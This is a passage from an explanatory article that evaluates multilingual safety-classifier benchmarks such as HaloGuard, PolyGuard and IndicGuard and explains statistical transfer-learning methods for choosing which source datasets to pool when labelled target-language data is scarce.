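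Training on the translations changed English scores little, by between −1.6 and +0.6 points across the eight tests. Joshi and colleagues give a single-language baseline only for English, so their results can't show whether a guard trained only on Hindi or only on Thai would have done better in that language.

Cultural adaptation raised the overall average by another 1.1 points, to 82.8, but lowered scores on RTP-LX in six of the nine languages, including by 2.6 points in Thai and 1.7 in Arabic. These drops are surprising because RTP-LX is a test of toxic prompts that people translated and annotated by hand, partly to capture harm specific to a culture. Synthetic jailbreaks and stricter filtering then brought the overall average to 84.2.

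Training on a few languages seems to provide most of the benefit. A guard trained on English and Hindi averaged 79.1 on prompts in 17 languages. Adding Arabic and Japanese raised that to 84.3, and going from four training languages to twelve added only one more point. The 17 test languages include the training languages, so part of each gain comes from testing on languages newly added to the training data.

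### False alarms in Hindi and Thai

HaloGuard 1.0 has the worst losses among these systems. Its developers tested it on PolyGuardPrompts, a 17-language benchmark that comes with PolyGuard, a family of guard models that Kumar and colleagues released in 2025. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each of the two HaloGuard versions flagged and the share of harmful prompts that each missed.

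| Language group | Flagged harmless, 0.8B | Missed harmful, 0.8B | Flagged harmless, 4B | Missed harmful, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |

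*HaloGuard 1.0* presents these figures as a separate internal evaluation and treats their agreement with the PolyGuardPrompts score as reassuring, but the two evaluations are almost certainly the same, because weighting each group by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts reproduces the published averages. The last two rows therefore probably describe Hindi and Thai alone, since they are the only Indic and Southeast Asian languages in that benchmark. The guard's performance in Bengali, Tamil or any of its seven African languages remains unknown.

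The developers also compare these false-alarm rates with a 4.3% rate for English that comes from different tests. On this benchmark, the English rate is 22%, so most groups do about as well as English, and only Hindi and Thai do far worse.

The developers blame a shortage of harmful examples in the two groups, but by their own figures, harmful prompts make up 29% of the Indic data and 30% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 25% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data and 27% of the European data. A shortage would also be more likely to make a classifier miss harmful prompts than flag harmless ones. The choice of translation model doesn't explain the gap either, because one model translated both the Indic data and the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, and another translated both the Southeast Asian and European data.

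Joshi and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard model on the same benchmark, and it scored 83 in both Hindi and Thai and 88 in English, so the languages themselves are not the obstacle. HaloGuard's smaller version scored 66 in Hindi and 67 in Thai. PolyGuard had an advantage, though, because its training data and this benchmark both include translations from the same English collection, WildGuardMix.

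The follow-up, *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026), judges chatbots' responses as they appear. It uses PolyGuard's training data, PolyGuardMix, which has 1.9 million rows in 17 languages and combines translations with real multilingual conversations. The team trained a separate multilingual model on the roughly one million rows that include a response, and kept the English model for English. The multilingual model scored 83.1 on the responses in PolyGuardPrompts, compared with 74.1 for the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard model.

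The result is weak evidence about the effect of pooling languages, because Lenin and colleagues trained no single-language versions for comparison. They also refined the model with new training data based on its benchmark failures, so the 83.1 probably overstates how well it would do on unfamiliar text.

### Tests that are translations too

Most of these scores come from tests first written in English. Such a test can show whether a guard recognises a request for stolen credit-card numbers in Hausa, but not whether it catches insults that exist only in Hausa or wrongly flags harmless Hausa expressions that look like insults. An English test set translated into Italian, for example, would never have contained the *porca puttana* tweets that Nozza's cross-lingual classifiers misclassified.

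Training and test data can also share the stylistic features of one translation system. Bramhecha and colleagues used Google Translate for both, so IndicGuard was tested on the kind of prose it was trained on. This partly explains its reported lead of 5.6 points over CultureGuard, as does CultureGuard's training on only one of the ten South Asian languages, Hindi. The lead on responses is further inflated. CultureGuard's scores on the complete test are identical in every language to its scores without jailbreaks, apparently because someone copied the wrong column.

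CREST did worse when Bansal and Mishra tested it on content that didn't begin as a generic English benchmark. The larger model scored an F1 of 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of questions that violate local cultural norms. All the questions count as harmful, so by the formula above the model caught about 40% of them. The smaller model caught 53%.

CREST did better on IndicSafe, a set of prompts in Indic languages with labels that reflect local norms. Its F1 on the harmful class was 81.8 on the original prompts and 84.9 on English translations. An English-only guard scored 88.1 on the same translations, which suggests that translating users' messages into English and having an English guard judge them could be an alternative to training on translated data. But this score doesn't measure how many harmless prompts either guard flagged, and translating every message would add delay and translation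 errors.

Errors in the English labels carry over into every translation. Astroware's staff reviewed 1,420 cases in which HaloGuard 1.0's classifications differed from the labels in English benchmarks, and judged the label wrong in just over half. One benchmark, for instance, labels a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" as harmful. The staff were judging their company's own model by its own policy, so their count of benchmark errors is probably too high. But any wrong label appears 17 times in a benchmark translated into 17 languages, so the benchmark's larger size does not average out the errors.

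Bramhecha and colleagues report that IndicGuard flagged none of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an English test with some innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. This result may come from a counting mistake. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, but the reported percentages fit a count in which IndicGuard flagged 263 prompts and the scoring treated only one of the 450 as harmless. If IndicGuard did flag 263, at least 63 of those were harmless, which makes its false-alarm rate at least 25%.

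## Testing each source on target data before pooling it

A team with a few hundred labelled posts in the target language can use some of them to test each source. It trains one classifier with the source and one without it, compares them on held-out target posts, and drops the source if including it makes the classifier worse. Statisticians have developed procedures based on this idea that have proven guarantees. The proofs cover only linear models, which are far simpler than fine-tuned language models. But in a linear model, the difference between two labelling rules is a list of numbers, so statisticians can calculate how much target data a team needs to detect a given difference.

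### One parameter per word

A linear classifier turns each post into a list $x$ of $p$ numbers, for example how often each of 20,000 words and phrases occurs in it. Logistic regression, the usual linear model for yes-or-no labels, gives the probability that a post is harmful as

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x^\top\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ holds one parameter per word. A word with a positive parameter makes a post more likely to be harmful. If $\beta$ is the target's true list and $w^{(k)}$ is the list for source $k$, model shift is the difference $\beta-w^{(k)}$. Its size $h$ is the sum of the absolute differences over all the words.

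With 20,000 parameters and 500 target posts, many settings of the parameters fit the labels equally well, and most of them would do badly on new posts. The lasso narrows the choice by adding $\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$ to the training loss. This L1 penalty grows as any parameter moves away from zero, so most parameters stay at exactly zero and only words that clearly improve the fit get a nonzero value. The method suits problems where only a small number $s$ of the words matter. The squared error of the estimated parameters is then of the order of $s\log p/n_0$, where $p$ is the number of parameters and $n_0$ is the number of target posts.

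### Pool first, then correct

If a team knows which sources are informative, it can pool them and then correct the result. *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression* (Li, Cai and Li, 2020) developed this approach for models that predict a number. *Transfer Learning under High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Tian and Feng, 2021) extended it to logistic regression and related models.

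Let $A$ be the set of informative sources, $n_A$ their total number of examples and $\ell$ the loss on one example (half the squared error, or the logistic loss). The target counts as dataset 0. The first step fits one lasso to everything:

$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\left\{\frac{1}{n_A+n_0}\sum_{k\in A\cup\{0\}}\sum_i \ell\big(y_i^{(k)},x_i^{(k)\top}w\big)+\lambda_w\|w\|_1\right\}.$$

The second step keeps $\hat w$ fixed and fits a correction to the target examples alone:

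$$\hat\delta=\arg\min_\delta\left\{\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_i \ell\big(y_i^{(0)},x_i^{(0)\top}(\hat w+\delta)\big)+\lambda_\delta\|\delta\|_1\right\}.$$

The final parameters are $\hat\beta=\hat w+\hat\delta$. Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values, so the second penalty makes it costly for the target's parameters to differ from the pooled ones. (Other methods apply such a penalty while fitting all the datasets at once.)

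Suppose a phrase is harmful in 30% of target uses and 50% of source uses, and there are 100 target labels and 900 source labels. Without a penalty in the first step, the pooled estimate is about 48%. The second step corrects this towards the average of the target labels but stops $\lambda_\delta$ short. If that average is 30% and $\lambda_\delta$ is 0.1, the final estimate is 40%. If the source rate were 35%, the pooled estimate of 34.5% would already be within 0.1 of the target average, so the correction would be zero, leaving in place a small difference that could be noise.

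This works best when the source and target differ on only a few common phrases. A pooled classifier might give *porca puttana* a high parameter because of data from other languages, but even a modest Italian sample contains the phrase often enough to correct it. A source that flags all profanity differs from a tolerant forum in the parameters for hundreds of swear words, most of which are too rare in the target sample to outweigh the penalty.

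Li and colleagues show that the squared error of the two-step estimate is of the order of

$$\frac{s\log p}{n_A+n_0}+\min\left(\frac{s\log p}{n_0},\;h\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n_0}},\;h^2\right),$$

where $h$ is now the largest difference among the sources in $A$. The first term is the error of a lasso whose examples all came from the target. The second is the price of the difference. In the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Suppose 16 of 500 parameters matter and there are 150 target examples and 2,000 source examples. Leaving out the unknown constants, the target-only error is 0.66 and the first term only 0.05. A difference of $h=0.5$ adds 0.10, and beyond about $h=3.3$ the second term alone reaches 0.66, so borrowing gains nothing.

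Covariate shift increases the error caused by a given difference in labelling rules between source and target. In Li and colleagues' analysis, $h$ is multiplied by a factor that depends on how differently the features vary together in the two datasets. When $h$ is zero the factor has no effect, so text of any kind would help if the labelling rules matched exactly. That conclusion requires the linear model to be correct, and a classifier with one parameter per word can't represent how the meaning of "snake" depends on the words around it.

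### Trans-Lasso: mixing candidate models

In practice, nobody hands the team the set $A$. Li and colleagues' answer, Trans-Lasso, builds several candidate models and averages them:

1. Split the target examples into two halves.
2. Rank the sources by their apparent distance from the first half. For each feature, compare how strongly it goes with the outcome in the source and in the target, then add up the squares of the largest differences.
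3. Form a series of source sets: none, the closest source, the two closest, and so on up to all of them. Run the two steps on each set, using the first half of the target data.
4. Use the second half to choose the weight of each model in the average.

The ranking keeps the number of candidates small. Twenty sources have more than a million possible subsets, but this procedure tries only 21. If $Q$ is the squared error on the second half and $\hat\beta_l$ is the model from set $l$, the weights $\theta_l$ are positive or zero, add up to 1 and minimise

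$$Q\Big(\sum_l\theta_l\hat\beta_l\Big)+\sum_l\theta_l\,Q(\hat\beta_l).$$

The first term is the error of the averaged model, which can be low even if the individual models err in opposite directions. The second term favours models that do well by themselves.

The candidates always include a lasso fitted only to target data, which comes from the set with no sources. However bad the sources are, the average's prediction error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most $4\sigma^2\log(K/t)/n_0$ with probability at least $1-t$, where $K$ is the number of sources, $n_0$ is the number of target examples and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the target. For 20 sources and 95% confidence, this bound is $0.16\sigma^2$ with 150 target examples and $0.016\sigma^2$ with 1,500.

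This guarantee is limited because the target-only candidate learns from only half of the target examples. By the formula above, its error is about twice that of a lasso trained on all of them. Trans-Lasso could therefore cause negative transfer without violating the guarantee. In simulations, Li and colleagues also ran the procedure with the halves swapped and averaged the two results, which should recover some of the lost accuracy.

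Those simulations had 150 target examples, 500 parameters and 20 sources of 100 examples each. In one set-up, informative sources differed from the target in 2, 6 or 12 parameters, and harmful ones differed in 50. When most of the sources were informative, the two-step method using all 20 had lower error than the target-only lasso. As harmful sources replaced informative ones, the two-step method's error rose above the lasso's, so the correction step does not make it safe to pool sources without screening them. Trans-Lasso stayed close to an oracle in most settings. It fell clearly behind when the informative sources differed in 12 parameters, because the ranking no longer separated them reliably from the harmful ones.

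Li and colleagues also tested Trans-Lasso on human tissue samples, predicting the activity of a gene called JAM2 from 1,079 other genes. Each brain tissue in turn was the target, with 126 to 237 samples, and the other tissues supplied about 14,800 samples on average. Trans-Lasso had the lowest error in every target tissue and improved on the target-only lasso by 17% on average. In the frontal cortex, using every source without screening could do worse than using none. For 25 other genes, using every source without screening mostly did about as well as the target-only lasso, while Trans-Lasso did best overall.

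### Trans-GLM: one trial per source

Tian and Feng's method, Trans-GLM, is closer to what a moderation team would do, because it works with yes-or-no labels and judges each source by its effect on held-out predictions. It divides the target data into three folds. For each source, it fits a pooled lasso to the source and two of the folds, then measures the loss on the third. After three rounds, every target example has served once as test data. A target-only lasso goes through the same rounds. If $\hat L_k$ is the average loss with source $k$ and $\hat L_0$ is the average loss without any source, the method keeps the source when

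$$\hat L_k-\hat L_0\le C_0\max(\hat\sigma,\,0.01),$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the target-only lasso's three losses. Tian and Feng set $C_0=2$. The final model comes from running the two steps on the target and all the sources that passed.

Testing each source separately can miss errors that add up when the sources are pooled. Suppose nine sources have 100 labels each for an ambiguous phrase, and the phrase is harmful 12 percentage points more often in all nine than in the target. With the same noise variance of 1 as in the earlier averaging example, pooling 100 target labels with any one source lowers the expected squared error from 0.010 to 0.0086, so each source should pass its own test. But pooling the target labels with all nine sources raises the error to 0.0127. The correction step can undo some of this increase, since all nine sources err in the same direction.

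Tian and Feng prove that, with enough data and a suitable $C_0$, the test very probably selects exactly the informative sources. The theorem assumes that every other source is far from the target, so it doesn't cover sources at intermediate distances, which a team would find hardest to judge.

In simulations with ten sources, 200 examples per dataset and 2,000 parameters, the labels in harmful sources depended mainly on features that did not affect labels in the target. When few sources were informative, using all ten gave worse results than using none, even with the correction step. Trans-GLM performed almost as well as the oracle. With 100 or 150 examples per dataset, it sometimes did worse than the oracle, apparently because it missed informative sources or included harmful ones.

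The method's main test on real data was to predict which party won each county in the 2020 US presidential election, using facts such as the county's population and income. Eight states served as targets, each with the other 48 states in the dataset as sources. The table shows the percentage of test counties that each method got wrong, averaged over 500 random splits.

| Target state | Target-only lasso | Pooled lasso | Two steps, all sources | Two steps, screened sources |
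|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Georgia | 7.0 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Illinois | 5.7 | 7.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Michigan | 11.5 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Minnesota | 12.5 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 10.3 |
| Mississippi | 7.5 | 22.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| North Carolina | 15.6 | 12.7 | 9.7 | 9.3 |
| Virginia | 9.5 | 21.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Average | 9.3 | 11.9 | 6.2 | 6.1 |

Simple pooling caused negative transfer in four of the eight states and nearly tripled the error in Mississippi. The correction step removed all of that harm by itself, and screening lowered the average error by only another 0.2 points. Here the sources were evidently similar enough to the targets for the correction to work without screening, unlike the harmful sources in the simulations.

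A better model would have helped about as much as borrowing data from other states. Boosted decision trees trained only on the target state's data had an average error of 6.4%, and in Mississippi their error of 5.3% was lower than that of every lasso method. A team that already has a stronger model might therefore gain much less from other states' data.

### What 100 held-out posts can reveal

Suppose a team holds out 100 labelled posts and its target-only classifier gets 80% of them right. The standard error of that score is

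$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}}=0.04,$$

or 4 points. If adding a source lowers the true accuracy to 77%, the loss is smaller than the standard error of either score. Testing the two classifiers on separate sets of 100 posts would give the difference a standard error of nearly 6 points.

Testing both on the same posts reduces the noise. Many posts are easy for both classifiers or hard for both, and these reveal nothing about the source. Only posts that exactly one classifier gets right affect the comparison. If the target-only classifier alone is right on a share $b$ of the $n$ posts and the pooled one alone on a share $c$, the standard error of the difference is

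$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With 6 posts of the first kind and 3 of the second, the difference is still 3 points but its standard error falls to about 3. A loss of one standard error is still easy to mistake for chance. To detect a 3-point loss four times out of five with a significance test at the 5% level, the team would need about 780 posts. With separate test sets, it would need about 2,900 posts in each.

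Testing many sources makes mistakes more likely. If 20 sources each lower the classifier's score by 3 points and each comparison has a standard error of 3 points, about three will look harmless or even helpful. The problem is worse for rare classes. If 20 of the 100 posts are harmful and the classifier catches 14, its 70% recall has a standard error of about 10 points.

Trans-GLM tests both models on the same posts in each fold, but its tolerance depends on how much the target-only model's loss varies from fold to fold. The variation that matters is in the difference between the two models' losses. Suppose the target-only losses are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and adding a source raises each of them by 0.1. The tolerance is 0.2, so the source passes even though it does the same harm in every fold. The tolerance is also erratic, because it relies on a standard deviation estimated from only three losses.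 Even if the losses were independent and normally distributed, the estimate could easily be anywhere from a sixth of the true value to nearly twice it.

Tian and Feng found that using more than three folds can improve the selection, but it requires more computing. The added computing is small for a linear model. With a fine-tuned language model, testing 20 sources with five folds would require 100 training runs, plus five for the baseline, and each source would need several random seeds to separate its effect from the randomness of training.

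### Calculating the gain from each chunk of source data

Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin (2025), in *When to Transfer*, proposed calculating whether borrowing data will help instead of measuring it on held-out labels. Their method can also use only part of a source. In each round it scores a chunk of examples from every source and adds the best one, stopping when no chunk seems worth adding. The underlying model uses a ridge penalty, the sum of the squared parameters, which leads to exact formulas for the expected error in regression.

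The transfer gain $\Delta$ is the expected target error without the source examples minus the expected target error with them. For a single parameter and no ridge penalty, $\Delta$ is positive exactly when the source is within the break-even limit from the averaging example. The true difference $h$ between source and target is unknown, so the method estimates it from the fitted source and target models. Noise makes the square of this estimate too large on average, so the formula for the estimated gain $\hat\Delta$ subtracts the expected excess. Without a ridge penalty, $\hat\Delta$ is correct on average.

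Cherkaoui and colleagues derive a test that accepts a harmful chunk with probability at most $\delta$. It requires the estimated gain, adjusted for any bias, to exceed $\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$ standard deviations, which is 4.4 for $\delta=5\%$. (The published statement reverses the inequality, but the proof is right.) In the averaging example with 100 target and 900 source labels, the estimated gain cannot exceed 0.018, while 4.4 standard deviations are at least 0.055, so the test would reject even a source identical to the target. The test becomes more useful with more parameters, because the gains add up faster than the noise. With about 40 similar parameters, an identical source would pass roughly half the time.

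The researchers acknowledge that the test can be too cautious, and their experiments use a looser rule. A chunk passes if

$$\hat\Delta-\alpha\,\widehat{\mathrm{SD}}(\hat\Delta)>0$$

with $\alpha=0.01$, so the margin for error is one hundredth of a standard deviation. The guarantee does not apply to this rule. In the averaging example, the clearly harmful source at $h=0.2$ would still pass about 31% of the time if the team had to take all 900 labels or none.

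Even the stricter test depends on strong assumptions. The linear model must be correct for both datasets, and the user must know how noisy each one is. The bias and standard deviation also depend on the true parameters, so the user can only estimate them. The guarantee covers a single decision about a fixed number of examples, but the search makes many decisions. Each time, it picks the highest of several noisy scores, which favours chunks whose gain it has overestimated. For classification, the test also needs the true probability that each validation post is harmful, and the proof assumes that the estimated gain is correct on average, which may not be true.

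In simulated regression problems with 50 parameters, the looser rule reduced error when the source was close to the target and target examples were scarce, and it matched the target-only model when the source was far away. The benefits were smaller on real data. Cherkaoui and colleagues split a spam dataset and a housing dataset into dissimilar source and target groups, and most methods performed about as well as the target-only model. On the housing data, the methods' main benefit was avoiding the harm that full pooling caused.

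The simulated classification results are more relevant to moderation but less encouraging. Simple pooling beat the selective method when source and target were close, and the selective method only matched the target-only model when they were so different that pooling did serious harm. Screening prevented that harm in these tests, but it never beat both alternatives by using the helpful part of a mixed source. Cherkaoui and colleagues suspect that yes-or-no labels carry too little information, much like very noisy measurements in regression.

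### When a source cannot share its posts

All three methods need the source posts themselves, which a platform may be unable to release for privacy reasons. Tian (2026), in *Multi-Source Transfer Learning of Sparse Single-Index Models*, requires each source owner to send only a list of estimated parameters. The model is

$$y=f_k(\alpha_k^\top x)+\text{noise},$$

where $\alpha_k$ combines the features into one score and $f_k$ is an unknown curve that turns the score into an outcome. Each dataset can have its own curve. Two platforms could therefore rank posts in the same order but differ in how strict they are, and the stricter one would still be a good source. If one platform counts swearing as harmful and the other does not, the scores themselves differ, and the problem of model shift remains.

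Tian offers two ways of combining the lists. One averages them and then corrects the average towards a target-only estimate, with a penalty like the one in the two-step method. The other corrects each list separately, then combines them using the weights that bring the result closest to the target-only estimate. Either way, the quality of the correction depends on an estimate from scarce target labels. The method also assumes continuous features, so a text classifier would need a language model's numerical representations of posts instead of word counts.

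## Screening sources with a penalty during training

Trans-Lasso and Trans-GLM choose sources by fitting many models and comparing them. *Simultaneous Estimation and Dataset Selection for Transfer Learning in High Dimensions* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead builds source selection into the training objective. Each dataset keeps its own parameters, and a penalty grows with the difference between a source's parameters and the target's, up to a fixed maximum. Training merges nearby sources with the target, because merging removes the penalty and barely worsens the fit. A distant source incurs the maximum penalty however far away it is, so it doesn't influence the target's parameters.

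### Model shift as a distance

This approach treats model shift as a distance between two lists of parameters, and the choice of distance can change which source counts as closer to the target. Suppose one source differs from the target by 0.1 in the parameter for each of 200 swear words, while another differs by 2 in the parameter for a single slur. The L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences, is 20 for the first source and 2 for the second. The Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences, is about 1.4 for the first and 2 for the second.

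Neither distance accounts for how often a word occurs. A difference of 2 counts the same for a word that appears in one of every 10 posts as for one that appears in one of every 100,000, although the common word affects far more decisions. In a neural network, two very different lists of parameters can even produce identical labels, so a small distance is informative but a large one may not be.

### The truncated penalty

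Let $\theta_0$ be the target's parameters, $\theta_k$ those of source $k$, $n_k$ the number of examples in dataset $k$ and $\ell$ the loss on one example. For a linear model, Li, Liu and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\ell\big(y_i^{(k)},x_i^{(k)\top}\theta_k\big)+\lambda_P\sum_{k=0}^{K}n_k\|\theta_k\|_1+\sum_{k=1}^{K}n_k\lambda_k\min\big(\|\theta_k-\theta_0\|_1,\,\tau\big).$$

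The losses measure how well each dataset's parameters fit its own examples, and the terms with $\lambda_P$ are ordinary lasso penalties. The last sum is the truncated penalty, with strength $\lambda_k$ and cutoff $\tau$. The penalty grows by $n_k\lambda_k$ per unit of distance up to $\tau$, then stays at $n_k\lambda_k\tau$. If either $\lambda_k$ or $\tau$ is zero, the method fits every dataset separately. If both are very large, all the datasets must share one set of parameters, which is blind pooling.

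The flat part of the penalty makes the objective harder to minimise, because it can now have several local minima, solutions that are better than everything close to them but not necessarily the best overall. The algorithm replaces the problem with a series of easier ones:

1. Fit a lasso to each dataset alone.
2. Measure how far each source's parameters are from the target's.
3. Drop the penalty for sources at a distance of $\tau$ or more, and charge the others in proportion to their distance, with no maximum. Every local minimum of this simplified problem is also a global one, so standard methods can solve it.
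4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new parameters until the objective stops falling.

A dropped source can return if the target's parameters move closer to the source's parameters. The dataset owners exchange only parameters during these steps, so the owners of the sources can keep their posts private.

### Which source survives?

Suppose an ambiguous phrase is harmful in 30% of 100 posts in the target language, 35% of 900 posts in source A and 90% of 5,000 posts in source B. With only one parameter per dataset there is no need for a lasso penalty. If $r_k$ is the rate observed in dataset $k$, the objective is

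$$\tfrac12\sum_{k}n_k(\theta_k-r_k)^2+\lambda\sum_{k=A,B}n_k\min(|\theta_k-\theta_0|,\tau),\qquad \lambda=0.05.$$

Blind pooling estimates the target's rate at 0.81, because B supplies five sixths of the posts. Without truncation, the penalty does even worse, at 0.88. In blind pooling, A's pull on the shared estimate keeps growing as the estimate moves away from A. The penalty caps that pull at $n_A\lambda=45$, while B's can reach 250, so A no longer keeps the target's estimate from moving toward B.

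Truncation creates a good solution, but it leaves a bad one in place:

| Solution | Target estimate | Objective at τ = 0.08 | Objective at τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge A with the target, drop B | 0.345 | 20.1 | 50.1 |
| Merge B with the target, drop A | 0.888 | 21.2 | 26.6 |

The good solution has the lower objective at $\tau=0.08$, but the bad one has a much lower objective at $\tau=0.2$. The penalty for dropping a source is proportional to its size, so dropping B adds $250\tau$ to the objective, while dropping A adds only $45\tau$. Merging B with the target misrepresents the target's 100 posts badly but adds only about 17. The two solutions have equal objectives at $\tau\approx0.086$. If B had 50,000 posts, they would be equal at about $\tau=0.007$, far below the gap of 0.05 between A and the target.

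The starting point matters as much as $\tau$. When the algorithm starts from each dataset's own fit, A is 0.05 from the target and B is 0.60 away. Both settings of $\tau$ therefore keep A and drop B, and the algorithm ends at 0.345. At $\tau=0.2$, this is the right answer only because the algorithm does not reach the lowest point of its objective. If it started from the blindly pooled estimate, all the distances would be zero and B would pull the target to 0.88 in the first round. A would then be more than $\tau$ away, so the algorithm would drop A and end at 0.888 with either setting.

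Starting from separate fits is better, but the result then depends on the target's own estimate, which is noisy when labels are scarce. In the earlier averaging example, with 100 target labels and 900 source labels, the algorithm at $\tau=0.08$ would drop the helpful source, whose true difference from the target is 0.05, about half the time. It would keep the harmful source, whose true difference is 0.2, about 12% of the time. Raising $\tau$ to 0.2 would make it drop the helpful source only 9% of the time but keep the harmful one half the time. Trans-GLM has the same difficulty with held-out posts, and moving the decision into the training objective does not solve it because this adds no information about the target.

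### What the theorem guarantees

Li, Liu and colleagues compare their method with an oracle that pools the informative sources with the target and fits one lasso. They prove that, with enough data, the oracle's solution is a local minimum of their objective. The main conditions are that the informative sources are within a small distance $h$ of the target, that $\lambda_k$ is large enough, and that every other source's own fit is more than $2\tau$ from the target's true parameters.

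The proof concerns solutions near the oracle's answer. Moving an informative source's parameters away from the target's would increase the penalty more than it improved the fit, so the two stay equal. An uninformative source is on the flat part of the penalty, where small changes in the target's parameters don't change the penalty. Its parameters therefore stay at the values that best fit its own data, and it has no effect on the target.

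In the example with sources A and B, B is 0.60 from the target, so any $\tau$ below 0.30 meets the distance condition. That includes $\tau=0.2$, where the oracle's answer of 0.345 is a local minimum but not the lowest one. The theorem doesn't establish which local minimum the algorithm will reach. A separate result shows that the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds at a point that satisfies the usual conditions for a minimum. The researchers present the two results together as a justification of the method, but neither shows that the algorithm stops at the oracle's answer. The theorem also doesn't cover sources that are further than $h$ from the target but closer than $2\tau$.

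Reaching the oracle's answer would not always be enough, because the oracle pools everything within $h$. For linear regression, the squared error of its estimate is of the order of

$$\frac{s\log p}{n}+s\,h^2,$$

where $s$ of the $p$ parameters matter, as before, and $n$ counts the examples in the target and all the informative sources. The second term comes from a stronger lasso penalty. Sources that differ slightly from the target can give small nonzero values to words that should have none. Raising the lasso penalty by about $h$ removes those values, but it also shrinks each of the $s$ important parameters by about $h$, which adds $h^2$ to the squared error $s$ times over.

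The error bound for the two-step method in the previous section levels off once borrowing stops helping, but the bound here doesn't. In that section's numerical example, the target-only error was 0.66, leaving out constants. The oracle's error is about 0.21 at $h=0.1$ and slightly above the target-only error at $h=0.2$, whereas the two-step bound stays below the target-only error until about $h=3.3$.

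In exchange, the result doesn't require features to vary together in similar ways in the source and target data. Two-step methods do, and Li, Liu and colleagues construct an example where they could fail. In it, the source parameters are close to the target's and the feature correlations are almost the same in all three datasets, but the gap that the correction step must close grows with the square root of the number of features.

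### Simulations

The researchers tested the method on simulated regression problems with five informative sources and five harmful ones. They set one parameter to −0.4 in all ten sources and 0.4 in the target, so every source had the same error in that parameter. They then tried an optional final correction on the target data, like the second step of the two-step method. The table shows the average Euclidean distance between the estimated parameters and the target's true parameters in the easiest and hardest of four settings.

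| Method | Similar features, few differences | After correction | Dissimilar features, many differences | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-only lasso | 0.738 | – | 0.788 | – |
| All ten sources pooled | 1.088 | 0.838 | 1.260 | 1.048 |
| Five informative sources pooled (oracle) | 0.737 | 0.374 | 0.773 | 0.449 |
| Sources chosen as in Trans-GLM | 0.737 | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.451 |
| Truncated penalty | 0.381 | 0.324 | 0.460 | 0.411 |

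Pooling all sources without screening did harm that the final correction could not undo. The truncated penalty cut the error to roughly half that of target-only training in the easiest setting and did nearly as well in the hardest. Both the penalty and the version of Trans-GLM's test in this comparison picked exactly the right sources every time, so the penalty method's advantage must come from how it estimates the parameters afterwards.

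The truncated estimate was also about twice as accurate as the oracle's estimate before correction, so the algorithm cannot have been finding the local minimum in the theorem. Li, Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to estimating the target and its differences from the sources at the same time, but leave a proof for later work. The simulations are therefore good evidence that the method can work, but they don't confirm the theory.

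The final correction helped here because all the sources shared an error. In other simulations, without that error or the harmful sources, the correction made the pooled estimates slightly worse in every setting.

Gains were smaller when outcomes were yes or no, as they are in moderation. In simulations with matrix-shaped inputs and four sources, two useful and two harmful, the truncated penalty with the final correction lowered error compared with training on target data alone, by 36% for numerical outcomes and 10% for yes-or-no outcomes. In the yes-or-no case, it failed to exclude a harmful source 6% of the time, and its error was slightly higher than the oracle's. Cherkaoui and colleagues found a similar weakness in their selective method.

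### Film reviews and air quality

The first test on real data used film reviews from IMDb. The task was to predict a reviewer's rating, from 1 to 10, based on which of 993 common words the review contained. Each of four genres with relatively few reviews was the target in turn, with the six other genres as sources. The table shows the mean squared error on test reviews.

| Target genre | Training reviews | Target-only lasso | All sources pooled | Truncated penalty | Truncated penalty, corrected |
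|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 1,002 | 7.95 | 8.03 | 7.42 | 7.42 |
| Thriller | 655 | 11.24 | 8.35 | 7.39 | 8.06 |
| Sci-Fi | 223 | 11.43 | 7.78 | 7.09 | 7.09 |
| Romance | 193 | 8.37 | 5.67 | 5.75 | 6.09 |

The truncated penalty beat the target-only lasso in all four genres and had the lowest error of any method in three. In the fourth, Romance, it did slightly worse than blind pooling and clearly worse than TransFusion, a competing method that scored 5.26. The final correction, meant to protect against bad sources, raised the error for Thriller and Romance. When there are few target reviews, the correction can add more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias.

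These results barely test protection from harmful sources, because blind pooling was worse than the target-only lasso only for Action, by about 1%. Pooling presumably did so little harm because words like "boring" mean much the same in a review of any genre. The largest gains are also over very weak baselines. The dataset leaves out ratings of 5 and 6, and if the reviews were spread evenly over the other eight ratings, predicting 5.5 every time would give an error of 10.25. The target-only models for Thriller and Sci-Fi did worse than that. The results come from a single run, so small differences such as the one for Romance could be due to chance.

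The second test was to predict whether Beijing's air would be polluted the next day. For each day in February 2019, the researchers trained on the previous 31 days of hourly readings for six pollutants, with eight other Chinese cities as sources. The truncated penalty most often kept Zhangjiakou, which borders Beijing, and Shenzhen, which is at the other end of the country. It kept three other nearby cities less often, so distance would have been a poor guide to relevance.

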